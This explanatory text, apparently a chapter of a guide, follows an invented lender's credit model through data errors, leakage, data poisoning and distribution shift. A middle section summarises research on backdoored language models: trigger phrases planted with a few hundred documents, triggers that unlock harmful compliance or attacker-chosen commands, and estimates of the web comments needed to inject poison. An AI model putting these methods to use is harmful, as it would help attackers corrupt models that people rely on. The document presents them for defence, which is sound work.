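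To measure the problem, the lender should compare a sample of recorded defaults with its bank statements. A sample of 200 recorded defaults would contain about 55 false ones, compared with about four in a random sample of 200 borrowers. To find real defaults that it missed, the lender needs a separate sample of loans recorded as repaid. Once it finds the cause of the errors, such as a rule that ignores payments in transit over a bank holiday, the lender can correct the rule and use it to relabel every loan.

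Software can look for wrong labels too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used confident learning, a method that flags cases where a model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. After human reviewers checked the flagged cases, the researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on those benchmarks. This method is probably less useful in lending. A picture's content determines its correct label, but a borrower with a predicted risk of 4% can still default, so most of the flagged cases would be real but unexpected defaults.

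### Samples that leave people out

Training data can underrepresent some groups of applicants even when every entry is correct. If self-employed people make up 15% of applicants but 3% of past borrowers, the tree's predictions for them rest on few cases. Comparing the training data with all recent applications, including refused ones, shows which groups are underrepresented. Giving each self-employed borrower about 5.7 times the weight of any other borrower raises their share to 15%, but it adds no information about kinds of self-employed people missing from the data.

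Including only loans that have ended can also distort the sample. Liashkov and colleagues point out that a benchmark based on the American platform LendingClub does this. The recently issued loans in it are therefore mostly early defaults and early repayments. A lender can avoid this problem by predicting default within the first 12 months and training only on loans that are at least 12 months old.

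Selective outcomes are harder to handle. The lender finds out whether people repay only if it approved them. Suppose its employees once approved a few applicants with very large debts because each had a guarantor, but didn't record the guarantors in its database. Nearly all of these applicants repaid, so the tree learns that very large debts are safe. Ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake, because the held-back test cases are also approved borrowers.

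Retraining can turn this into a feedback loop. Suppose self-employed borrowers usually default at a rate of 6%, but a bad year pushes it to 9%, and the retrained tree refuses them. The next year's data then contains no new self-employed borrowers, so the estimate stays at 9% and the lender keeps refusing them after conditions have recovered. The lender loses money on mistaken approvals but can learn from the defaults, whereas mistaken refusals don't show up in the repayment data. Over the years, it is therefore likely to become too strict with some groups without noticing.

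### Learning about refused applicants

The cheapest remedy is reject inference, in which the lender estimates how refused applicants would have repaid and adds these estimates to the training data. The lender bases the estimates on approved applicants, so they are weakest for the refused applicants who differ most from that group. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi (2024) tested a version of this method on data from a randomised trial that represented all applicants, and found only modest potential for improvement. Correcting the model's evaluation to account for refused applicants was more promising, and raised profit by about 8% when used to choose how many applicants to accept.

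A lender may also be able to buy data on how the people it refused repaid other lenders. This costs less than lending to them, but the data doesn't cover people whom every lender refused, and the other lenders' loans may have had different terms.

To measure directly how often the applicants a model rejects would default, a lender has to give some of them loans. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), the German lender Kreditech gave loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them, and their default rate was 1.7 times that of its accepted customers.

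The hypothetical lender can reduce the cost by approving a random sample of applicants just over its risk limit. Suppose 5,000 applicants a year have a predicted risk between 8% and 12%, averaging 10%, and the lender approves 1,000 of them at random. If the predictions are right, it loses an expected €100 on each loan, or €100,000 in total. An observed default rate of 10% would then put the true rate between about 8% and 12% with 95% confidence, which is just precise enough to confirm that the lender was right to refuse these applicants. If the true rate is 6%, the trial earns €100,000, and the lender learns that it has been missing out on about €500,000 a year in profit by refusing them. With only 200 loans, the expected loss falls to €20,000, but the margin of error is more than four percentage points. Repeating the smaller trial each year for five years would also produce 1,000 loans,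 though under changing economic conditions.

Since the lender approved one in five of this group, it should count each of these borrowers five times when it retrains. It also has to consider the harm to borrowers, because at a 10% default rate, about 100 people in the larger trial would fall behind on loans that the lender expected to be too risky. People who plainly can't afford a loan shouldn't be in the lottery, so the trial can't show what would have happened to them.

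### Leakage: fields from the future

Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that the model won't have when it makes a real decision. Suppose the lender's customer table contains the number of debt-collection calls made to each customer, updated daily. The lender takes 10,000 old loans, of which 500 defaulted, and attaches today's call counts. It had called 450 of the defaulters and 190 of the 9,500 good borrowers. Among the people it called, 70% defaulted, against 0.5% of the rest. A decision tree that splits only on call counts looks excellent on held-back cases. But the lender has had no reason to call new applicants, so the tree predicts a 0.5% risk for all of them and approves everybody.

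The team can fix this leak by rebuilding the field as it stood on the day of each application. Calls made before that day about an earlier loan are legitimate information. To find other leaks, the team has to check when each field's value became known. Liashkov and colleagues found that many public credit datasets contain fields that lenders filled in after the outcome, such as recovered amounts and days overdue.

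Suspiciously good results can be a sign that the answer has leaked into the input data. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) reports perfect scores in predicting which engineering students would drop out, because two fields, current enrolment and graduation, encoded the answer. Without those fields, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the cases of interest, fell from 1.00 to about 0.94.

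Other leaks produce ordinary scores. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares ten models, all with an AUC of about 0.89. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (in lending, a defaulter) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Removing two fields that reflected an existing diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. An AUC of 0.89 would not have alarmed anybody, and switching models would not have helped. The Kreditech data had 2,410 fields, and *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, notes that leaks are more likely when there are many fields because it is hard to scrutinise each one.

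In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers that documented errors in 294 studies across 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage. Complex models had seemed to predict civil wars far better than older statistical models, but they did not perform substantively better once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't show how common leakage is overall, because they come from researchers who were looking for errors, and companies rarely publish their own errors.

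Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much different kinds of data leakage matter by running 600 comparisons on eight datasets, each time training one model correctly and one with a deliberate leak.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC, in points of 0.01 |
| --- | --- |
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, calculated with test cases included | +2.42 |
| Choosing the most predictive fields with test cases included | +1.93 |
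| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training data | +1.52 |
| Putting fields on a common scale with test cases included | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians calculated with test cases included | −0.11 |

The category in the top row was random, so the whole gain was false. The inflation was 5.87 points with about two cases per category and 0.61 with 50. A lender that replaces each employer's name with its employees' default rate would therefore get most of this inflation from small firms. Duplicates inflated the measured performance of random forests, which combine many decision trees, by 2.55 points, but that of a simpler statistical model by only 0.65. Sharma did not test fields containing future information, which can do far more harm, as the collection calls example shows.

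Sharma's rule is to split the data first and then calculate everything from the training data alone. A lender should also divide the loans by date and keep all of a customer's loans on the same side of the split. Liashkov and colleagues add that a split by date needs a gap between the training and test data as long as outcomes take to appear. A model deployed in January can't have been trained on December's loans, because nobody knows yet who will repay them.

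Written guidance hasn't been enough to enforce such rules. According to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), reporting checklists did not keep leaked results out of the studies that summarise whole fields. The paper argues for software that rejects a leaking step when somebody tries to run it, especially now that AI systems write much of this code. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor extension that finds and repairs three common kinds of leak. *MLE-STAR* (2025), an AI agent that writes machine-learning code, checks each script before running it because generated scripts can use test data improperly. Such tools can enforce the split, but they can't tell from the code that the lender makes collection calls only after it has approved a loan, so somebody still has to record when each field becomes available.

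### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome only because of a coincidence in the training data. Unlike a leaked field, it is available at decision time. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that detected pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital but did not work on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently.

The invented lender could have a similar problem if it introduced version 7 of its application form during a promotion that attracted many weak applicants. The tree would learn to associate version 7 with high risk. When the lender later moved everybody to version 7, it would start refusing people it should approve.

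A random split won't expose this, because the coincidence involving version 7 appears in both the training data and the test data. The lender can instead leave out one source or period, train on the others and test on the one it left out. A steep drop in performance suggests that the tree relies on a pattern specific to certain sources or periods. The lender can then remove suspect fields one at a time to see which is responsible. Removing a field may not be enough, since the date or the website can reflect the same coincidence. Adding data from a period when ordinary applicants also used version 7 would solve the problem.

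### Code that differs between training and use

Even a sound model gives wrong outputs if the live system prepares its inputs differently from how the training code did. Engineers call this training-serving skew. The US credit bureau Equifax had an error of this general kind in 2022, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on one of its credit-scoring servers on 17 March 2022. The CFPB found that the company had put "test code" into a live system. The new code calculated date-dependent inputs, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas worked as designed but used wrong inputs until 8 April. Equifax concluded that it had scored more than 600,000 people at least 10 points too low, including 139,000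 who lost 25 points or more. Thousands may have received worse credit offers.

A second coding error that March duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up it found 10,000 more, some possibly dating back to January 2020. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings. The $15 million penalty in the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* covers both the coding errors and the company's handling of disputes.

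Unity, which makes software for video games, told investors in its *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) that a platform fault had made its advertising tool less accurate, and that bad data from a large customer had helped spoil part of its training data. It estimated that the two problems, including delays to new products, would cost about $110 million in 2022. Unity had to rebuild the data, then retrain and improve its models, before it could win back revenue.

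To catch such differences before release, the lender can run the same 1,000 past applications through the training code and the live code and compare every field. This test can miss a fixed date, because on the day a developer sets it, it matches the current date. The lender should therefore repeat the comparison with the system clock set a month ahead. If a tree uses missed payments from the past 12 months, the code with the fixed date would still count one from 12 and a half months before the new date, while the other code would not.

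The best repair is to use the same code to compute the model's inputs in training and in live decisions. If the live system also saves the exact inputs behind each decision, the lender can train the next model on those inputs instead of reconstructing them. Shared code removes the mismatch, but a wrong formula will still produce errors in both places, so the team also needs a few test cases with answers worked out by hand.

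### Searching for the most harmful errors

Teams often test their data cleaning by deleting or changing entries at random, but real errors tend to cluster. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAVAGE, a program that searches for the realistic pattern of errors that does the most harm.

The user chooses a type of error (missing values, wrong labels or missing people), limits the share of records it may affect and can rule out implausible patterns. SAVAGE then searches for the fields that do the most harm when they determine who is affected. It starts with single fields, keeps the most harmful and tries adding a second field to each, then a third. For each combination, it adjusts details such as the age range and the probability of an error, using earlier attempts to choose the next. In each attempt, it corrupts the training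 data, repeats the whole cleaning and training process, and tests the new model on clean data. The underlying framework can describe several types of error at once, but the search handles one type at a time.

Zhu and colleagues used seven datasets with between 442 and 3.2 million records, including default records for 30,000 credit-card customers and 3.2 million US loan applications. When under 10% of the values in a single field were missing, the AUC fell by more than 0.05 with most cleaning methods. At 30%, most losses exceeded 0.15. Wrong labels and people missing from the data did more harm than missing values. On a dataset of employee resignations, errors in 25% of records pushed the AUC below 0.45 with every cleaning method, which means the model ranked people worse than chance.

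Random errors did little harm by comparison. In a test on income data with 10% of records affected, the worst of 100 random patterns left the AUC at 0.85, while SAVAGE's pattern cut it to 0.58. Patterns that experts designed by hand also missed the worst cases. On a diabetes dataset with a 10% limit, a hand-made pattern lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.88, and SAVAGE's lowered it to 0.81. With a 30% limit, the score was 0.87 with the hand-made pattern and 0.36 with SAVAGE's.

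None of the common cleaning methods was reliable. Filling gaps with the median did worse than using the mean in every experiment, because errors can switch the median of a yes-or-no field from one value to the other. Methods that estimate missing values from similar records or from other fields tended to do better. DiffPrep, which adjusts the cleaning to suit the model, had the best AUC in three of four tests with wrong labels or missing people in 5% of records, but its results were less stable. Its code doesn't support decision trees, so the invented lender couldn't use it. H2O, which just fills in means and rescales the fields, never came first but gave fairly stable results.

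The effect of the cleaning method also depended on the model. With errors in 30% of the income records, the gap between the best and worst methods was 0.2 for decision trees and 0.1 for random forests. This is a reason for the lender not to use a single tree, although a forest is harder to explain to an applicant.

These are worst cases, and the study doesn't report how often they happen. In the diabetes test, values went missing only for people who had the disease. Zhu and colleagues consider such patterns realistic, and they found that other fields could predict the gaps very well in 91% of the census columns they examined. Many census gaps are there by design (a child has no occupation), which weakens this evidence. Still, a comparable fault is easy to imagine at a lender, for instance if debt collectors overwrite the income field when they open a defaulter's file. Searching for such harmful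 patterns took less than 20 minutes on a 1% sample of the loan applications, and the patterns found lowered AUC by more than 0.15 on the full data.

### Errors that the design has to allow for

The lender can fully correct errors in units, joins and dates, but it can't fill in the missing outcomes for applicants it refused or for loans that are too recent. Because each new model creates new refusals, the lender has to keep approving a small number of borderline applicants by lottery, and budget for this permanently. The newest usable loans are a year old, so the model will always be somewhat behind the economy, which is one reason to watch for drift after release.

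Some wrong labels will also remain after any audit. Suppose the lender learns from an audit that it wrongly records between 1% and 3% of good borrowers as defaulters, spread evenly. If loans are worth making up to a true risk of 8%, the cutoff in recorded risk is then somewhere between 8.9% and 10.8%. Applicants below that range are worth approving, and those above it are not. The right decision for applicants within the range depends on the actual error rate, so it makes sense to have an employee check their original documents.

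Companies have the least control over data from outside. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 disputes a month from people who say their files are wrong, and a lender that buys such data can't check most of it. The lender can show refused applicants the figures it used and let them correct mistakes. But applicants could also use this to falsify figures, as the European bank's loan officers did, so the lender should ask for evidence with each correction and keep the original entry.

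## Protecting training data and acquired models from tampering

Checks for accidental errors look for records that seem out of place, such as monthly incomes twelve times too high, but anyone who corrupts a lender's data on purpose will try to make the false records look ordinary. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for tampering with training data or a pre-trained component so that the resulting model misbehaves. Poisoning the data works because a training algorithm treats every record as true. Anyone who can add or change loan records can therefore change the default rates that the invented lender's predictions are based on.

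### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, change its output for particular cases, or plant a hidden trigger for later use.

An angry employee could make the model less accurate overall by swapping "repaid" and "defaulted" on a random share of loans. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a simple statistical model, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on one collection of images of handwritten digits when 20% of the labels were wrong. A random forest never lost more than 0.75 points on the same digits. But in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the share of wrong labels rose to about 60%. A lender will notice damage on this scale if it tests the model on cases with correct labels.

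Changing one kind of decision takes far fewer records. Suppose 20 of the lender's 200 past borrowers with large debts defaulted, so the tree predicts a 10% risk for such applicants and refuses them. The lender then buys data in which a broker has planted 51 fake loans to similar people, all marked as repaid. The recorded default rate falls to 20 in 251, or 7.97%, and the tree now approves the whole group, at an expected loss of €100 per loan. If the lender trains on 40,000 loans, the fake ones make up 0.13% of its data and hardly affect the model's overall accuracy.

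A backdoor is a hidden trigger pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer, while inputs without the pattern get normal answers. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, planted triggers in models for several kinds of tables, including one of 589,000 loans. Some triggers used values outside the normal range, which a range check would catch. Others combined three common values that never occurred together in clean records. To plant these, an attacker had to alter up to 3% of the records. They then worked almost every time in most tests, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary cases. The attacks also worked on XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. On the loan data, an attacker who left every label correct had to alter only about twice as many records, so checking recorded defaults against bank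 statements would not expose the attack.

The backdoor attack in *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) needed to poison only 1% of the training records in most tests. On a bank's marketing data, XGBoost then gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 94% of inputs with the trigger, while its accuracy on other inputs stayed near 85%. On card-fraud data, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time, though older and simpler attacks did about as well. The attacker in these tests had access to the whole training set, which a data supplier might have but a customer would not.

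Neither study tested a single small decision tree like the hypothetical lender's. Such a tree probably has less room for a trigger, and an employee can read every branch and question any that approves people for an odd combination of answers.

Some newer models for tables need no training on the lender's data. The lender supplies a set of past records along with each application, and the model bases its prediction on them. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack that plants the trigger in those records. A lender using such a model therefore has to guard the records as carefully as training data.

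### Who could tamper with a lender's model

| Who | What they could change | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Employee or contractor with database access | Any record, label or line of training code | Almost nothing per record, but a log may identify them |
| Data supplier | Every record it sells to the lender | Almost nothing per record |
| Customer or broker | Applications and repayments that later become training data | A real loan, repaid with interest, for each good record |
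| Publisher of a downloadable model | The model itself, before the lender receives it | One round of tampering, which reaches every business that downloads the model |

People can also corrupt training data without meaning to. The loan officers at the European bank lowered their customers' recorded liabilities to get loans approved. If the bank had trained a new model on those entries, the model would have learned that people with modest debts default more often than they really do.

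Customers who want to mislead the model have to spend money. Suppose fraudsters repay some loans to make a group look safe and default on others. To keep the group's default rate at 8%, the lender's break-even point, they have to repay 11.5 loans for every default, so they gain nothing overall if all the loans are the same size. But the tree counts a €500 loan the same as a €10,000 one, so the fraudsters could repay many small loans and default on a few large ones. The lender can prevent this by weighting each loan by its amount in training.

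### The 250-document study

A lender might download a language model to sort bank transactions into categories such as salary and rent. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that tampering with a model would require control of a fixed percentage of this text, an impractical amount for a large model.

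Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Larger models generally received more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish.

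With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but still wrote normally without it. None of the models learned this from 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

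The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed.

Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to a fraudster, and more complex behaviour may take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters. It also considers getting any documents into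 a training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number needed.

### What experiments in 2026 found

Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, attempts often succeeded regardless of the amount of clean data.

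Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent issues a computer command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the initial training text, then trained the models further on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, none of five models ever issued the command, although they trained only one model for each setting. With 2,500, a 4-billion-parameter model issued it for 1.4% of requests containing the trigger, a rare string of characters. With about 500,000, or 0.1% of the text, that figure rose to 10.5%, and to 92.7% when the trigger was instead an ordinary-looking file path. These percentages count a request if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries.

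How well a trigger works also depends on the model and the behavior the trigger is meant to cause. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a trigger for wrong classifications worked nearly every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. However, Llama-3.1-8B was among the easiest models to poison with a trigger that stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

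Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a trigger. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferred answers switched off a trigger planted during fine-tuning, but the same kind of training left the triggers of Hu and colleagues almost unchanged. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. In the largest model, the text raised preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of this effect than smaller ones, whereas the command attack worked better on larger models. A lender therefore can't assume that the developer's later training has removed the effects of tampering.

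Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it is to get text into a training set through website comments. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they planted in copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated tools can post that many comments.

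### Controls, and what each one misses

A lender can control what enters its own systems, even though it can't inspect the web text behind a downloaded model. It should begin by recording provenance, meaning where each item came from. For a loan record, that includes the supplier, the date of arrival and every later change. For a downloaded model, it includes the publisher, the version and any add-ons. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the lender can find and remove every record it supplied. Provenance doesn't show whether a record is true, though, and even a trustworthy supplier can pass on false data it bought elsewhere.

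The lender should restrict who can change training data and training code, and require a second person to approve each change. The system should log the old and new values somewhere the people making the changes can't edit. These controls stop casual tampering and make it easier to catch insiders who tamper. They don't protect against false records that arrive in a normal delivery or authorised staff who enter false figures.

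The lender should also tie each approval to an exact version of the dataset or model, because a publisher can replace a file without changing its name. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a suitable method, it is practically impossible to alter the file without changing the code. Before each use, software can recalculate the checksum and stop if it differs from the approved one. This check detects only changes made after approval. A file that was poisoned earlier will pass, and so will a replacement if the attacker can also overwrite the stored checksum.

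To find false records in new deliveries, the lender can compare them with a trusted set, such as its own loans whose outcomes it has checked against bank statements. In the example of the 51 made-up loans, similar borrowers default 10% of the time, so the chance that 51 real loans would all be repaid is 0.9^51, or about 0.5%. That makes the delivery look suspicious. A more patient broker could also get the group under 8% by sending 138 loans including seven defaults. Real loans would produce so few defaults about 3% of the time, so a lender that checks 40 groups should expect about one such result by chance. The broker could also send five false loans a month, since five repaid loans in a row are not unusual. The lender should check each supplier's running total as well as each new batch.

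Simple outlier checks are even weaker, and the ones Tajalli and colleagues tried did not catch their poisoned records. Pleiter and colleagues had the most success with a method that looks for unusual activity inside a neural network, but Tajalli and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about the method could evade it in more than 78% of cases, even with the settings least favourable to the attacker.

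Before a retrained model replaces the old one, the lender should run both on the same past applications and look at every decision that changes. In the broker's case, a group of applicants with large debts would switch from refusal to approval, and an employee could look for the new records that caused it. The comparison can't distinguish poisoning from a real improvement in repayment, so somebody has to trace those records to their source.

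Ordinary tests will miss a hidden trigger unless a test case happens to contain it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates this with a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that adapts a downloaded model to a task. Training on 23 poisoned examples was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean test cases stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% however many poisoned examples the training data contained.

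Because tests can miss a trigger, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting and checking what a model does after deployment. The lender could limit its downloaded model's output to a fixed list of transaction categories. A trigger could still make the model label a gift as salary, but it couldn't make the model send data to an outsider.

Finally, the lender needs to keep a clean earlier version of the model, along with the data and code that produced it. With only the model, the lender could restore it but could not retrain it without the bad records. It is hard to know which version is clean. If a broker adds five false loans a month for 11 months, last month's model was trained on almost all of them. The lender may have to go back a year and accept an outdated model, or use its provenance records to retrain without that broker's data.

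### A guarantee by majority vote

All these controls can miss a few well-made false records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to prove that a limited number of such records can't change a decision.

Suppose the invented lender splits its loan records among 101 trees. A fixed formula assigns each record to one tree, using only information in that record, such as the loan number. Each tree trains only on its own records, and training must always give the same result for the same data. For a new application, each tree votes to approve if its predicted risk is below 8%, and the majority decides.

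Suppose 70 trees vote to refuse an applicant and 31 vote to approve. An attacker who inserts one record changes the data of only one tree, and so at most one vote. After 19 inserted records, the vote is at worst 51 to 50 and the applicant is still refused, but a twentieth could reverse the decision. In general, if the winning decision has a votes and the other has b, up to (a − b)/2 insertions, rounded down, can't change the result.

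Deleting a record also affects one vote, but altering a record can affect two because the altered version may go to a different tree. The 70–31 vote is therefore safe against only nine alterations. If the lender assigns records by loan number and the attacker can't change that number, an altered record stays with the same tree and the limit is 19 again.

The lender doesn't need to know which records are false. If it sees a vote of 70 to 31 and its data contains no more than 19 inserted records, trees trained without those records would have reached the same decision. It can also send applications with close votes to an employee, since a single false record could reverse a vote of 51 to 50. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers hidden triggers, provided that the trigger wouldn't already fool models trained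 on clean data.

However, each tree learns from only about 1% of the data. With 40,000 loans, each tree gets 396, including about 20 defaults if 5% of borrowers default. In a group of 50 loans, one default more or less moves the predicted risk by two percentage points, so many trees would vote wrongly on applicants whose risk is near 8%. The guarantee is only that the false records didn't change the decision, which may still be wrong. Using 11 trees would give each one 9% of the data, but even a unanimous vote would then withstand only five inserted records.

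The strength of this protection depends on how easy the task is. For at least half the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result against more than 500 insertions or deletions in the training data for handwritten digits, but only nine for CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. A later version of the method, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each record to train several models and gives stronger guarantees. There may be little left to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the models learn from as little data as possible. That argument depends on a conjecture that the paper does not prove in general.

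A guarantee against 19 records would not cover the broker's 51. The lender could instead spread its own loans over most of the 101 trees and give all of a supplier's records to a single tree. That supplier could then change only one vote, whether it sent 51 false loans or 5,000. But an honest supplier would also influence only one vote in 101, so the lender would have little reason to buy the data.

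## Testing how a model copes with unintended change

A model trained on clean, untampered data can still start making mistakes after release, because applicants, the economy and data feeds keep changing. The lender can't know which changes will come, but it can test the model on plausible ones. Three kinds of distribution shift matter, and each harms the model's predictions differently and needs a different fix.

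### Three kinds of distribution shift

The mix of applicants can change while each kind of applicant stays as risky as before. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls this covariate shift. Suppose half the past borrowers in the lender's low-debt group (up to €12,000) owed less than €6,000 and defaulted 4% of the time, while the other half owed more and defaulted 9% of the time. The tree doesn't separate the two halves, so it predicts the average default rate of 6.5% for everyone in the group. A new partner website then sends low-debt applicants, 90% of whom owe more than €6,000. Their true default rate is 8.5%, and the lender loses an expected €25 on each loan.

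Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is. Suppose a downturn raises defaults from 5% to 8%, but defaulters have the same mix of incomes, debts and jobs as earlier defaulters, and the same goes for people who repay. To update a predicted risk, the lender can convert it to odds (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) and multiply by the change in the overall odds:

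new odds = old odds × (0.08/0.92) ÷ (0.05/0.95) = old odds × 1.65

An applicant scored at 6% has old odds of 0.06/0.94, or 0.064. The new odds are 0.105, a true risk of about 9.5%. The lender still approves this applicant, because 6% is below its 8% limit, and loses an expected €77. An applicant scored at 5% now has a true risk of 8%, so lowering the limit on the old scores to 5% would restore the break-even point. AUC doesn't detect the change because it measures only how applicants rank by risk, and that ranking is the same.

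In concept shift, people who give the same answers become more or less risky than before. Suppose borrowers with variable-rate mortgages used to default at a rate of 4% and tenants at 6%. Interest rates rise, and the mortgage holders' rate jumps to 10% while the tenants' rate stays at 6%. The tree still ranks mortgage holders as safer than tenants, so any limit that accepts tenants also accepts mortgage holders. The lender needs to retrain the tree on recent outcomes, or apply a temporary rule to mortgage holders until it has them. A real recession would probably bring all three kinds of shift at once.

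### Holding out periods, places and groups

The lender should divide its data for testing in a way that matches how it will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, gives the example of two people who have the same transaction data. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split suits her. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions, so he has to train on earlier data and test on later data. A lender that will score next year's applicants has to do the same.

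*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) trains a model on all earlier years, tests it on the next year, then adds that year to the training data and repeats the process. Testing on several years is useful because results from a single calm year are a poor guide to how the model would perform in a recession. The drop in performance over time can be small. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports that three models for predicting default all had a somewhat lower AUC on later borrowers, but their ranking stayed the same.

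AUC can drop because new cases are harder to predict, even if the model isn't out of date. Suppose the lender's tree has an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test cases and 0.74 on the following year's loans. The lender can train a second tree on part of that later year and test it on the rest. If the second tree also gets 0.74, the later year was probably harder to predict. If it gets 0.78, something has changed that the old tree doesn't capture. For a fair comparison, the two trees need similar amounts of data. The lender should also compare predicted with actual default rates, since label shift can leave AUC unchanged.

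The lender can also hold out one region, website or large employer at a time, as it does when looking for shortcuts. A random split would put people from the same employer in both the training and test data, so the test would overstate how well the tree handles an employer it has never seen. *Beyond IID* tried random splits on two datasets that called for group splits. The correlation between the model rankings from the two kinds of split was only 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A lender that used the wrong split could therefore choose the wrong model as well as overestimate how well it performs.

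A model's average accuracy can hide a group for which it works badly. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports a simulation in which two majority groups made up 90% of the training data. The model averaged about 66% accuracy across the four groups but only about 31% in the worst one. The lender should report accuracy for the worst group alongside the average.

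With many small groups, though, the worst result is partly due to chance. If 20 groups of 100 applicants all have a true flip rate of 2%, there is about a 65% chance that at least one shows 5% or more. The lender should choose the groups in advance, give each a large enough sample, and retest any group with a surprisingly high flip rate on new cases.

### Corrupting fields and retraining the model

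To test how the model handles broken data feeds, the lender can alter past applications to contain the kinds of errors its own systems tend to produce. It might multiply incomes from one website by 12, set debts to zero for one month, or blank out income and employment history together. It should alter the raw form before import, so that the test includes the code that fills in missing values.

Damaging entries at random usually makes the system look better than it is. In the earlier missing-income example, a random sample shows an overall flip rate of 2%, with 11% for self-employed applicants and 1% for everyone else. But if the fault affects only one website, where three quarters of applicants are self-employed, the flip rate there is 8.5%, more than four times as high. A search program such as SAVAGE can look for harmful patterns the team hasn't thought of.

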